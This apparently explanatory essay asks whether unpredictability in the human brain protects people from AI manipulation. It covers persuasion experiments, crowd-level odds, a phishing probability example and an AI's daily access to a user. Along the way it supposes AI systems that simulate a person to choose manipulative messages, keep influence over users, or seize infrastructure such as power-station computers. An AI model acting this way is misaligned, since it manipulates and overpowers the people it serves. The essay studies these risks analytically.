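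If someone did build a working emulation of a person, chaos would not be enough to stop a machine from using it to influence that person. Suppose Ruth would accept a job abroad 60% of the time after one message and 40% of the time after another. The machine could run the emulation 100 times with each message. The difference of 20 percentage points would almost always be clear, because chance would usually change it by no more than about 7 points. The machine could then send the message more likely to get the decision it was aiming for, even though it could not predict what Ruth would decide.

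Researchers can find inputs that reliably make artificial neural networks behave strangely. AI Impacts also doubats that a machine could find an image or text that does this to people if their precise responses are unpredictable. But a stimulus can have a reliable effect without producing the same neural spikes each time. Nearly everyone who looks at a well-known optical illusion sees it, although no two viewers' neurons fire in the same pattern. Neural chaos does not settle whether much more dangerous stimuli of this kind exist.

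Experiments on persuasion are more informative than either argument. In some of them, AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than human persuaders did. An AI might do this by working out what will persuade each listener, or it might make better arguments to everyone. An average result is consistent with both explanations.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues separately tested how training, instructions and personal information affect a model's ability to persuade. Nineteen language models tried to change the minds of almost 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues through written conversations. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Personal information about the listener added less than one percentage point.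 The most persuasive models filled their messages with facts and apparent evidence, but also made more false claims.

Personal information mattered more in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another person or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. The two studies differ on how much personal information helps, but in both the model persuaded people using at most a short description of them, without brain scans or forecasts of their thoughts.

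Researchers could measure these effects precisely without being able to say whose mind would change, because they assigned people at random to different conversations and compared the groups' average opinions afterwards. If the average moves by ten points on a 100-point scale, everyone may have moved by ten points, or one person in five may have moved by fifty, and a campaigner might not care which. Chaos in the brain may help determine which people respond on a given day, but the experiments show that it doesn't prevent the average from moving.

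It does not follow that a machine could make anyone do anything. Moving a person's opinion on a political question by a few points is a much smaller effect than making her take a job against her will. People outside an experiment can also end the conversation, and they may learn to resist. AI Impacts observes that people in financial markets look for patterns and act on them, which tends to make the patterns disappear. A persuasive technique may likewise become less effective once many people recognise it.

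One commenter thinks people are already easy to manipulate, even for a manipulator that is not superintelligent. AI Impacts proposes checking how far the most effective human brainwashing has gone, but has not done so. The result would be a useful lower limit on how far people can be manipulated, but it could not show the upper limit, just as the best human chess games did not show how well a computer could play.

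Heninger and Johnson are more convincing when they say that unpredictability makes it harder to gain "precise, long-term control" over someone. No experiment on persuasion has come close to achieving such control. But many people would consider themselves manipulated long before anyone controlled them precisely.

### What different kinds of power require

Some kinds of power would require a forecast of an exact trajectory. To make Ruth say a particular sentence to her employer at three o'clock on a day next spring, with only one remark tonight, an agent would need to know how every later conversation and passing thought would affect her. It would need similar knowledge for any scheme that relies on starting a long chain of accidents and not intervening again. Noise enters the chain at every step, so extra intelligence would hardly help. If the third step of Heninger and Johnson's argument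 is right, no agent can have this kind of power.

To have power over a large group, an agent needs good odds but doesn't need to know what any one person will do. Suppose its message persuades 5% of readers, while a rival's persuades 4%. Among ten million readers, the agent's message persuades about 100,000 more people. If readers decide independently, chance will usually change the total by less than a thousand.

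Real readers influence one another, which makes the total less certain. If the correlation between any two readers' decisions is 0.01, the share persuaded varies by about 2.2 percentage points from one campaign to the next, however many people read the message. This is more than twice the advantage of the better message, so the rival could easily win a single campaign by luck. An agent that runs many separate campaigns would still persuade more people overall, so the crowd's unpredictability protects people less against years of advertising than in a single election.

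Good odds are also enough when an agent needs the help of one person but doesn't mind who it is. If a fraudulent email has only a 1% chance of getting a password from any particular employee, sending it to 500 employees gives a chance of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

of getting at least one, provided that they respond independently and nobody raises the alarm. Each employee may be as unpredictable as a coin. A company protects itself better by making sure that one stolen password can't do much damage.

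Keeping power over a particular person for a long time usually requires repeated feedback, such as the recruiter got by calling Ruth. Most of all, the agent needs a way to observe the person and respond before she changes her mind again. An AI system that someone consults every day about her work, health and friendships has more of this access than any recruiter. She may be able to weaken the system's influence by talking to other people or no longer using it, but the chaos in her brain will not weaken it, because she will reveal her new mood in the next conversation.

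An agent with enough resources may not need to predict or persuade people, because it can remove their options, and being unpredictable then gives them little protection. For example, it can buy the property they rent, lock a door, or take control of the computers that run a power station.

Unpredictability protects people most when an agent needs one particular person to make one particular choice at a set time and cannot try again. Suppose a night guard is the only person who can unlock a laboratory door, and he has a minute to decide whether to believe a telephone caller. If he is close to undecided, even a superintelligence may be unable to predict what he will do. But a guard who has already decided never to open the door to a caller is safer, even though anyone could predict his answer.
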